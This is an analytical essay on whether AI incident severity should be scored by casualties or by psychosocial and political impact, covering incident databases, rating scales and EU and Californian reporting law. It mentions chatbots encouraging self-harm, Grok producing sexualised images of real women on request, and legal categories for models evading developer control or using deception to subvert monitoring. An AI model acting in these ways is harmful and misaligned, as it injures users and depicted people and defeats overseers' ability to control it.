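# Casualty counts and psychosocial impact as measures of how severe an AI incident is

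## Severity, casualties and effects on the public

The severity of an incident is how bad its harm was, as distinct from how likely such incidents are. Most people who record accidents and attacks rate severity by casualties, meaning the people the event itself killed or injured. Another measure is the event's effect on everybody else, including people who were nowhere near it but became afraid, fell ill, changed their habits or demanded new laws. Scholars of terrorism have argued about which measure to use since the 1970s. People who record AI incidents now face the same choice. These incidents are events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, or allegedly led, to harm.

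On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car controlled by an automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and left that to the human operator, who was distracted by her phone. The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing cause.

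The other case has no known deaths. In nine days around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X, many of them for users who had asked it to undress women in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries banned the chatbot, as AFP reported in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

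The Tempe crash was more severe by casualties, with one death compared with none for Grok. Grok appears far more severe by the number of people reached or the political reaction. However, the 1.8 million figure counts images rather than women, and it doesn't measure how much distress the images caused. The crash also had consequences beyond the one death. The Board used it to press the federal road-safety regulator to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars on public roads, and to press Arizona to make developers apply before they test. A fair comparison of the two events' wider effects would require measuring those effects for both.

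### What a severity score is for

Whether the crash or the images should score higher depends partly on what the score is for. The simplest use is ranking. For example, in the Institute for Economics & Peace's *2026 Global Terrorism Index Briefing* (2026), Pakistan overtook Burkina Faso as the country most affected by terrorism in 2025.

Investigators can also use severity to decide which events deserve their time. The US road-safety regulator has opened 46 "special crash" investigations of Tesla's self-driving and driver-assistance technology in a decade, according to Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. Something other than a death presumably led the agency to investigate the rest.

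Tracking trends in AI incidents also requires severity scores, which incident records are poorly equipped to provide. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, interviewed practitioners in government safety institutes, companies, civil society and universities, who consistently wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or severe. A raw count of incidents does not show this, because it combines how readily people report incidents, how widely AI is used, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm.

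A raw count also gives every entry equal weight. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They were interested in the number of conversations, however, and estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two the year before. Some of the twelve entries concerned a single person, three reported safety tests, and three others were composites, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The rise was therefore sixfold when measured in entries and at least five-thousandfold when measured in conversations. Neither figure separates conversations that ended in a death from those in which the chatbot merely failed to object.

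Measures of severity have legal force when they set a reporting threshold, the level of harm at which a law or a company's framework requires somebody to report an incident or act on it. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the European Union's definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that are serious in the ordinary sense, and that California's law for frontier AI developers covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Harms outside these categories may therefore leave no official record, however many people they affect.

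These uses have different requirements. A company deciding whether it must report an event needs an answer within days, when it will often know whether anybody died but almost never how many people will go on to develop depression. Casualties may therefore be the better trigger for reporting. A historian comparing two decades of incidents can wait for the depression figure, so a wider measure may be better for that purpose.

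### Casualties, and four meanings of "effect"

Casualties are easier to define than psychosocial impact, but a count still depends on which events are included. *Definition and nature of terrorism*, a chapter from a textbook on terrorism studies, compares two American sources. The Global Terrorism Database, a university project, lists 48,990 terrorist acts and more than 100,000 deaths for 2004 to 2013. The State Department's annual reports, which used a different definition and method, list 110,682 attacks and 161,449 deaths for 2005 to 2014. The one-year shift in dates can hardly explain a gap that large.

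With AI incidents, the difficulty is more often in establishing the cause. In June 2026 a Tesla ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles an hour and killed a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reports that federal investigators concluded he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. The death is undisputed, but it will count as harm from AI only in records that accept alleged causes.

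Psychosocial impact is the mental illness, distress, fear, changed behaviour and lost trust that an event causes, including among people who were not there. Political effect is the change in votes, laws, policy or institutions that follows the event. In ordinary speech, "effect" can mean either of these, or what the perpetrator was trying to bring about. It helps to keep these three meanings separate from one another and from deaths and injuries.

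In its narrowest sense, psychosocial impact means diagnosable illness, such as post-traumatic stress disorder or depression that begins after the event. Clinicians can test for these illnesses and researchers can count the people who have them. This makes them similar to physical injury, so someone who favours counting casualties could include them without changing their approach much.

Fear and changed behaviour are broader and less precise measures than casualty counts. The textbook's example is the murder of the Dutch film-maker Theo van Gogh by a radical Islamist in November 2004. Just before it, 12 percent of Dutch respondents to a Eurobarometer poll named terrorism among the two most important issues facing their country. A year later 40 percent did, a higher share than in Britain, where bombings had killed more than 50 people in July 2005, or in Spain, where bombings had killed almost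 200 in March 2004. However, the poll measured what people thought important, which is not the same as what frightened them. The London bombings also fell between the two Dutch polls, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to the murder.

Political changes are better documented. After the London bombings, the British Parliament passed the Terrorism Act 2006, which doubled the time police could hold terrorist suspects without charge from 14 days to 28. India passed its Prevention of Terrorism Act in response to an attack on its parliament in December 2001 and repealed it in 2004, after reports of abuse. It is less clear how such changes should affect a severity rating. Governments choose which laws to pass, so when a law does harm, it is arguable whether to attribute that harm to the attack or to the legislators. If the law is a good one, it seems odd to rate the attack as more severe because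 of it.

A perpetrator may never achieve the intended effect, and sometimes nobody can establish what it was. In 2009 a man drove a car into a crowd in the Dutch city of Apeldoorn, aiming at a bus carrying the royal family. He left no note and had no known ideology. The public prosecutor saw no reason to assume a link to terrorism, but the Global Terrorism Database lists the attack as terrorism. AI incidents often have no intended effect; for example, neither Uber nor the operator of its car was trying to convey anything to anyone.

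### Why terrorism scholars met the problem first

Many definitions of terrorism treat the effect on people beyond the direct victims as the purpose of the attack, whereas in a car crash or a factory fire that effect is a by-product. The political scientist Richard Jackson defines terrorism as violence, or the threat of it, that uses its direct victims to create fear in "a target audience for a political objective". On such a definition, a measure of severity that covers only the direct victims leaves out the effect the attacker intended. The analyst Brian Jenkins's much-repeated 1975 remark that terrorists want many people watching, not many dead, rests on the same idea.

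In *Defining Terrorism*, Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić (2026) collected 470 definitions of terrorism from scholars, governments and international bodies and recorded which of 33 elements each one contained. The table shows how often the definitions include the elements that concern people other than the victims, with violence for comparison. "Victim–target differentiation" means that the people attacked are not the people the attacker wants to influence.

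| Element | All definitions (470) | Academic and professional (396) | Organisational (66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence or force | 78.1% | 78.0% | 77.3% |
| Fear or terror | 51.5% | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Psychological effects | 32.8% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| Victim–target differentiation | 27.7% | 30.3% | 13.6% |
| Publicity or audience | 24.0% | 22.0% | 39.4% |
| Intimidation | 18.9% | 14.4% | 48.5% |

Fear appears in about half of the definitions of terrorism, and an explicit audience in about a quarter. Influence on the public is therefore a common but not universal part of the definitions, and violence appears much more often. Organisations mention intimidation more than three times as often as academics do. Lucić and colleagues say this is because governments and agencies need definitions that identify pressure on decision-makers for legal and enforcement purposes.

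Their own proposed definition keeps fear and "broader psychological effects" but drops publicity. They argue that some attacks never become public, so publicity is a possible result of the act, not an essential property of it. This seems right for a definition, but it doesn't justify leaving publicity out of a severity score, which is supposed to record what resulted from the act. Deaths are also only a possible result, since a bomb that fails to go off is still terrorism, yet they are counted when they occur.

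Terrorism datasets mostly count casualties and contain few measurements of fear. The Global Terrorism Database includes an act or threat of violence by a non-state actor only if it meets at least two of three criteria: a political, economic, religious or social goal; evidence of an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to an audience beyond the immediate victims; and a breach of international humanitarian law. An intended effect on an audience can therefore help an event qualify, but it isn't required. The record of each event is largely about the attack itself. The codebook from START, the research consortium that maintains the database, groups its variables under headings such as weapons, casualties and consequences, and has no heading for public reaction.

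The defence-intelligence company Janes grades attacks by size. An attack is "macro" if it kills at least ten people, wounds or abducts at least fifty, or structurally damages a notable building. An attack that kills one person is "micro". The murder of Theo van Gogh would therefore be micro, although concern about terrorism in the Netherlands more than tripled afterwards.

The Global Terrorism Index is meant to reflect the psychological effects of terrorism, but it doesn't measure them. Vision of Humanity's *GTI Methodology* explains that the index scores 163 countries on four yearly totals (attacks, deaths, injuries and hostages), then takes a weighted average over five years to reflect the "latent psychological effect" of terrorism. The averaging keeps past attacks in a country's score, much as fear might persist, but two countries with identical yearly totals get identical scores even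 if the public was far more frightened in one than in the other.

### Three positions and what divides them

One position is that severity should be measured by the number of people killed and injured, because those harms are grave and anyone can check them. The opposing position is that it should be measured by the effect on the public, because a casualty count misses most of an incident's effects. A third is to record both and not use either as a substitute for the other.

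If deadlier events reliably produced more fear, illness and legislation, casualty counts could stand in for all three, and the choice between counting casualties and measuring psychosocial impact would hardly matter. The Dutch poll suggests that deadlier events do not always have larger effects, but it is a single case with a confounding event partway through, and the question needs much better evidence.

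A gap between casualty counts and public reaction would not by itself justify scoring the reaction, because doing so may distort the severity score. Public reaction depends on media coverage, which is uneven. Lucić and colleagues cite research by Hase showing that news media readily call violence by Islamist extremists terrorism but rarely use the word for attacks from the far right or far left. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI incident databases built from news reports over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse harm. If a severity score rises with public alarm, these biases could be mistaken for differences in harm.

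The comparison between terrorism and AI may not hold. No published work appears to have applied the terrorism debate to AI severity scales, so applying it here is an inference. The argument for measuring public effect in terrorism depends heavily on the attacker's purpose, and most accidents have no purpose behind them. The Grok images are harder to classify. They appeared in public in enormous numbers and governments reacted, but the women in them were not a means of frightening another audience. Much of the harm was to the women themselves, and none of that harm would appear in a casualty count.

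## How AI incident databases rate severity

The AI Incident Database does not rate severity itself. In September 2024, neither it nor AIAAIC, another public repository, had a field for how bad an incident was, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Two outside groups have added ratings to the AI Incident Database's entries: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and later the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to rate every incident. CSET recorded psychological harm at first but then stopped, and the MIT tracker only recently added a category for it.

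### From news report to incident

Volunteers submit reports to the database, mostly news articles they happened to read. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by 2026, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and group reports of the same event into one incident. They had listed 1,460 incidents at the time of that count.

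Many harms never reach the database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. A contributor then has to find the report, and an editor has to judge it within scope. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the losses at these stages multiply. A fatal crash that a regulator investigates will probably be recorded. Their example of a harm that probably won't be is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, and that its owner eventually replaces before anyone has named the pattern. According to Hoffmann and Frase's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), more than 99 percent of the database's reports were in English in March 2023. In Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, says that the rise in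 recorded incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny.

Reliance on the press also affects how databases rate the incidents they include. News stories about a crash usually give the number of dead, but stories about sexual deepfakes seldom include how many of the women depicted became ill, because nobody has counted. Anyone who rates severity from these reports therefore has better evidence on casualties than on psychosocial impact.

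Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. It isn't clear when the algorithm came into use or when, if ever, the harm stopped. An editor could list one incident or a separate one for each family, and a severity scale would give very different results depending on the choice. The editors also accept some incidents with no identifiable victim, such as a report that YouTube had disproportionately recommended election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues think such harms to society are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

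### Deaths and disruption on one scale

CSET's first scheme, published as the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, gave each incident one overall severity level. Two annotators independently classified each of 100 incidents. Either of two kinds of harm was enough to put an incident on a given level, and the table lists them separately.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Other harm | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
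| Negligible | None | Small inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy | 46 |
| Minor | None | Limited damage to property, civil liberties, social stability or politics | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries, no deaths | Material effect on financial, property, social or political interests, or on civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few deaths or grave injuries | Significant disruption of the same interests across a region or country | 6 |
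| Critical | Many deaths | Serious disruption of the same interests across a country or the world | 1 at most |

The annotators left the severity of another 16 incidents as unclear.

Because the two columns share a set of levels, the scale implies that harms at the same level are about equally bad. On this scale, a few deaths are about as bad as significant disruption to a country's politics, and many deaths are about as bad as serious disruption to a country or the world. The definitions include no argument for these equivalences. They are also vague, since the difference between "severe" and "critical" disruption is largely the difference between "significantly" and "seriously". The Tempe crash would clearly be severe. The Grok images could be moderate, severe or critical, depending on whether an annotator thought that several national investigations and bans showed a disruption of civil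 liberties or only a material effect on them.

Every level of the severity scale from minor upwards also covers harm that nearly happened. A car that almost kills a pedestrian gets the same rating as one that does, so the scale mixes actual and potential harm. Annotators marked 15 of the 100 incidents as near misses.

Annotators recorded psychological harm in 18 incidents, one more than physical harm, but none of the scheme's severity levels mentions it. An annotator could have treated a mental illness as an injury, or distress as damage to somebody's "social interests", but the definitions don't make clear which applies.

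Annotators marked eight incidents as having caused deaths. The definitions imply that all eight should have been rated severe or critical, but at most seven were. At least one fatal incident must therefore have been rated lower or counted among the unclear cases.

### Tangible and intangible harm

In CSET's next framework, Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and later verify, and intangible harm, which generally nobody can observe directly. Death, injury, financial loss and property damage are tangible. Psychological harm, pain and suffering, and loss of trust are intangible. This division is close to the one between casualties and psychosocial impact, except that tangible harm also includes financial loss and property damage.

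They separate tangible from intangible harm on grounds of reliability and do not suggest that intangible harm matters less. In one example, a child cries after seeing a violent video on YouTube. A bystander can see the video and the tears, but the harm could have occurred without tears or a bystander, and it is much harder to verify afterwards than a broken arm. CSET's annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm, and they disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred at all. In one incident, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the result a disappointment, and others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

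When Hoffmann and Frase adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, they recorded only three kinds of intangible harm:

- detrimental content, such as misinformation and hate speech
- differential treatment based on a protected characteristic
- violations of civil liberties, human rights or democratic norms

The version of the framework for the database covers three categories of harm, chosen because they were fairly common in the database, interested policymakers, and were relatively easy to assess. It leaves out psychological harm and privacy, though later editions might add them. The framework gives deepfake pornography as an example of intangible harm because of its effects on reputation and mental health. In the database version, an annotator could presumably record the images as detrimental content but would have no category for the distress.

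This is decent evidence that people find it easier to agree about deaths than about psychological harm. It is only weak evidence about which is worse, because the disagreement was over whether harm had occurred. Leaving out psychological harm also means that nobody can use the annotations to find out whether such harm from AI is becoming more common.

The framework has no severity levels. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and "spread" (how widely a harm extends) to future work, and noted that research on measuring both was continuing, particularly for intangible harm. Rating the two separately would avoid a weakness of the first scale, whose upper levels combine the intensity of a disruption with its geographical reach. Paeth and colleagues report that successive revisions to the definitions reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because the annotators had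 different cultural and personal experiences.

### The MIT tracker's levels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses its *Harm Taxonomy* to rate each incident separately on 13 types of harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from CSET's work. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (broadly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. These additions appear to be recent, because *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed an export of 10 June 2026 that had only the original ten.

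MIT FutureTech, a research group that includes some of the tracker's team, published definitions of the levels for those ten categories when it asked experts to forecast harms from AI. Three of the ten appear side by side here.

| Level | Physical harm | Democratic norms | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | At most minor violations | At most moderately offensive content |
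| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Highly offensive content, or harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to a million deaths | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Large coordinated attacks, mass radicalisation |
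| 5 Catastrophic | Over a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |

Since level 2 for physical harm rules out any loss of life, "casualties" at level 3 presumably means deaths. The levels are very wide. One death and 99 deaths both score 3, and level 4 runs from about a hundred deaths to a million. The Tempe crash would score 3. An extract reproduced by Giudici and colleagues gives a 4 to a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew. The scale leaves room at level 5 for disasters far larger than any recorded AI incident, but as a result it groups together most of the fatal incidents that have happened.

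A death seems to count for more, relative to political harm, in the MIT table than on CSET's first scale, although the two sets of definitions are too loose for an exact comparison. In the MIT table, a single death is substantial, while election interference and a widespread misinformation campaign are only minor. On CSET's first scale, a few deaths were level with significant disruption of a country's political interests.

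Simon Mylius, who built the MIT AI Incident Tracker's original rating tool, writes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that he does not assert any equivalence between categories and that each level is relative to others in the same category. This position is reasonable but difficult to keep to in practice, because the categories share level names and the tracker's *incident timeline* lets users sort incidents by the highest rating in any category. MIT FutureTech likewise told its experts to use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several types of harm. Taking the highest rating treats a 3 for democratic norms as equal to a 3 for physical harm, and it is only one of several possible rules for combining ratings.

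The categories also differ in whether they count people. The privacy category does at levels 2 to 4. A breach of identifiable data is minor if it affects up to 1,000 people, substantial up to a million and severe beyond that. The toxic content category uses "thousands" at both level 2 and level 3, so those levels differ in the kind of content. A million abusive images of identifiable women would far exceed the "thousands" of level 3, but they do not obviously amount to the coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation of level 4.

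A scale for psychological harm could count people, as the privacy scale does, but it would also need to measure how ill or distressed they were. MIT FutureTech's table covers only the original ten categories, so it gives no guide to what makes psychological harm severe. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that distress and emotional dependence did not fit the existing level descriptions.

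A new category will not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers, because the tracker rates incidents one at a time and excludes these harms. Mylius told Booth that privacy problems, disinformation and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any one incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

### Ratings by a language model

A language model rates severity for the tracker because there are too many incidents for people to review. In the process Mylius described in April 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first read the reports of an incident, summarised them and listed the harms by category. In a second call, Mylius had the model rate the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The model also wrote a short justification for each decision so that a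 person could trace errors.

Withholding the commentary probably protects the ratings somewhat from alarmist coverage, but the press still determines which incidents enter the database and which harms the model can list.

Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off. The differences were more common in qualitative categories, such as harm to democratic norms, than in those defined by quantities, such as casualties. Ratings of an incident's wider effects are therefore likely to be less reliable than ratings of its casualties.

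The 20 percent figure is now out of date, however. In June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker (2025) announced that it was replacing its 0 to 10 scale with a simpler 1 to 5 scale, with definitions meant to be less ambiguous, and reclassifying every incident. A two-point error used to span a fifth of the scale and would now span half of it. The clearer definitions may have made such errors rarer, but the old spot checks can't show whether they did.

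The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study that provides the best evidence on the newer scale. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports of ten incidents and rated each incident for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on consensus ratings, which the team used to test eight language models.

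The team measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here O is the observed share of cases in which one rater chose level i and the other chose level j, and E is the share expected by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weights make a disagreement of three levels count nine times as much as a disagreement of one. The two reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, which by convention is only "fair". Their agreement on which risk tier of the European Union's AI Act each incident belonged to was higher, at 0.56.

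Several of the models agreed with the consensus severity ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* page similarly describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two independent experts, with an article to follow. That is a low standard if two experts' agreement is only 0.31. Such low agreement suggests that the scale or the news reports leave too much open for anyone to rate consistently, and that this is a bigger obstacle to reliable ratings than the model.

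A kappa of 0.31 is possible even if the reviewers usually chose the same level, because most incidents cause no harm of most types. In the June 2026 export, for example, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents were rated 1 for direct financial harm. When nearly all ratings fall on one level, chance agreement is high, and a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Squaring the differences between ratings also assumes that the steps between levels are equal, which nobody has shown.

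The agreement figure of 0.31 pools all ten types of harm, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers agreed more about deaths than about democratic norms. The ten types don't include psychological harm. A separate figure for each type would be the most useful result for choosing between casualties and wider effects as measures of severity. The team plans a larger study and a reclassification of the whole database. The project's home page, MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?*, still describes systematic validation as incomplete.

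### What the ratings look like in bulk

Giudici and colleagues analysed all 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 export. Each incident had 30 severity ratings, because the tracker gave separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm for each of the ten types of harm. They treat the ratings as ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 3, but the gap between them may differ from the gap between 2 and 3. Averaging or adding them may therefore be meaningless.

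One measure shows how close the ratings in a category are to the top of the scale. For direct harm, malicious content scores highest, at 0.359, followed by civil rights at 0.316. Physical harm scores 0.273 and environmental harm 0.250. Every incident has a rating in every category, including the many that injured nobody, so a category can score highly just because that type of harm is common in the database. The scores therefore don't show that the tracker treats malicious content as worse than physical harm.

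Giudici and colleagues' second measure shows how concentrated the ratings are on particular levels. It almost reverses the order of the first, with environmental harm at the top and malicious content at the bottom. Under the formula they use, a category would score about 0.462 if every incident had the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental harm scores 0.461, which, together with its low scores on the first measure, suggests that almost every incident in the database has the same low rating for environmental harm. They suggest that high scores may help to identify categories that deserve closer examination, but warn that the scores do not indicate greater severity. The warning seems more important, because a category in which hardly anything has been recorded can score highest.

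### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the much larger AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. CSET initially gave harm and near-harm the same rating, but the monitor separates them. It also lets users filter for death, physical injury and psychological harm as separate types.

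The monitor's counts are a poor guide to how much harm occurred. Mengesha and colleagues filtered it for American chatbot incidents involving those three types of harm, then repeated the self-harm search they had run on the AI Incident Database. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. This is partly because the monitor processes news in four-day windows, so articles about the same event published further apart can become separate incidents. An event that stays in the news, perhaps because of a lawsuit or a proposed law, may therefore gain entries without causing further harm.

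*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools records from the OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, uses a stricter rule that treats investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the incident that prompted them. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, the paper keeps them separate, on the reasoning that counting an incident twice does less damage than erasing one through a wrong merger.

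AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) listed 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024. Agarwal and Nene describe two groups of harms in its records. External harms affect individuals, society or the environment, while internal harms are reputational, operational, financial or legal and appear to fall on the organisation responsible. A regulator's fine or a public scandal can therefore count as a harm, so the recorded damage may include reactions to the incident. Only paying members could see the harm data, which made it difficult for outsiders to check how AIAAIC applied these categories.

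Agarwal and Nene propose adding a severity field, along with separate fields for physical and psychological harm. Their severity levels apply to critical digital infrastructure, such as telecommunications and power, and range from brief slowdowns to nationwide outages. Public anxiety about an outage would be recorded as psychological harm and would not affect the severity level. Deaths would not affect it either, unless an annotator interpreted the levels more broadly than the examples suggest.

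## What laws and company safety frameworks count as a serious AI incident

A reporting law's definition of a serious incident determines which events must be reported to the authorities, whereas database editors can list an incident first and rate it later. The European Union's definition lists kinds of harm, and one seriously ill person can be enough to meet it. California and New York mostly require bodily injury from one of a few causes. Fear or distress alone does not meet any of these definitions unless it amounts to illness.

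### The EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

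The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would apply the definition to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score credit applications or sort job applicants.

Psychological harm fits most easily under health. The Commission's list of serious harms to health, adapted from guidance on medical devices, includes "serious psychological disease". A disease is serious if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. Severe depression caused by an incident would therefore qualify, even in one person, but fear or humiliation that doesn't impair daily functioning would not. The list also includes conditions that require hospitalisation, so a psychiatric admission should count.

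The infrastructure category covers little social harm. An infrastructure disruption can count as serious because it causes "disruption in social and economic activities", but it must also be irreversible. The Commission's examples include contaminated water, destroyed equipment and civil registries that nobody can reconstruct. A power cut that frightened a whole city but ended the next morning would not qualify unless it caused another listed harm.

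The rights category is potentially the broadest, because discrimination or a loss of privacy can infringe people's rights without making anybody ill. It is also the only category without the word "serious". The Commission nevertheless proposes to limit it to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", since authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission doesn't say how many people must be affected for the scale to be large. Gomez and colleagues object that developers can't test for this category in practice. A developer would have to identify every relevant legal obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and then find signs of infringement in its own data.

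Effects on people's livelihoods or quality of life can help make property damage serious, but they don't count as property damage on their own. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, with which the Commission wants to align where possible, covers serious harm to "property, communities or the environment". The AI Act's definition leaves out communities, the category that would most obviously have covered lost trust or social division.

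Political effects can shorten the deadline for reporting a serious incident. A company normally has 15 days, or ten if somebody died, but only two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several member states, including the functioning of democratic institutions. However, the two-day deadline applies only to events that already count as serious incidents, so damage to democracy can't by itself make an event reportable. The deadlines are also a poor guide to severity. A disruption of infrastructure has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because the authorities may still be able to limit the damage.

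These rules are only partly in operation. The reporting duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 73* page. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July. They postponed the main obligations for a large group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so the reporting duty's date may not have changed. But the amendments also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so the duty probably covers few systems so far.

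The same amendments banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It applies regardless of how much distress the images caused, so EU law covers harms like those in the Grok case without a severity threshold.

### The Code of Practice and harmful manipulation

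Most chatbots and image generators run on general-purpose models, and the AI Act separately requires companies that provide the most advanced of these models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with this requirement. The Code keeps the Act's definition of a serious incident but specifies that serious harm to health can be "mental and/or physical". Signatories have 15 days to report such harm and 10 days to report a death.

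They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was hurt. It isn't obvious how this fits the Act's definition, which doesn't mention such breaches. The separate deadline suggests the drafters thought a bad enough breach was serious in itself.

The Code also requires signatories to assess four risks in advance: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This risk can be present without any casualties. The Code's examples of other risks to consider include public mental health, democratic processes and non-consensual intimate images.

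Manipulation is not among the harms that signatories must report, however. If somebody used a model to run an influence campaign, the model's provider would have to report it only if it led to a listed harm, such as illness or an infringement of obligations to protect rights. The Code therefore covers psychosocial and political harm much more fully in its rules on predicting risks than in its rules on reporting incidents. One possible reason is that a company can test whether its model is persuasive but can't easily tell whether a campaign changed anyone's mind.

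### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has separate definitions for the risks that developers must plan for and the incidents they must report. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of the following in a single incident:

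- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property

The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these:

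- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

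The 50-person threshold therefore applies to only some reportable incidents. An injury to one person is reportable if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and deception can be reportable before it harms anyone.

California's law counts casualties only if they have particular causes, so a death may not be enough to make an incident reportable. For example, if a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, its developer would probably not have to report the death, because nobody had stolen the model and it had not obviously escaped control.

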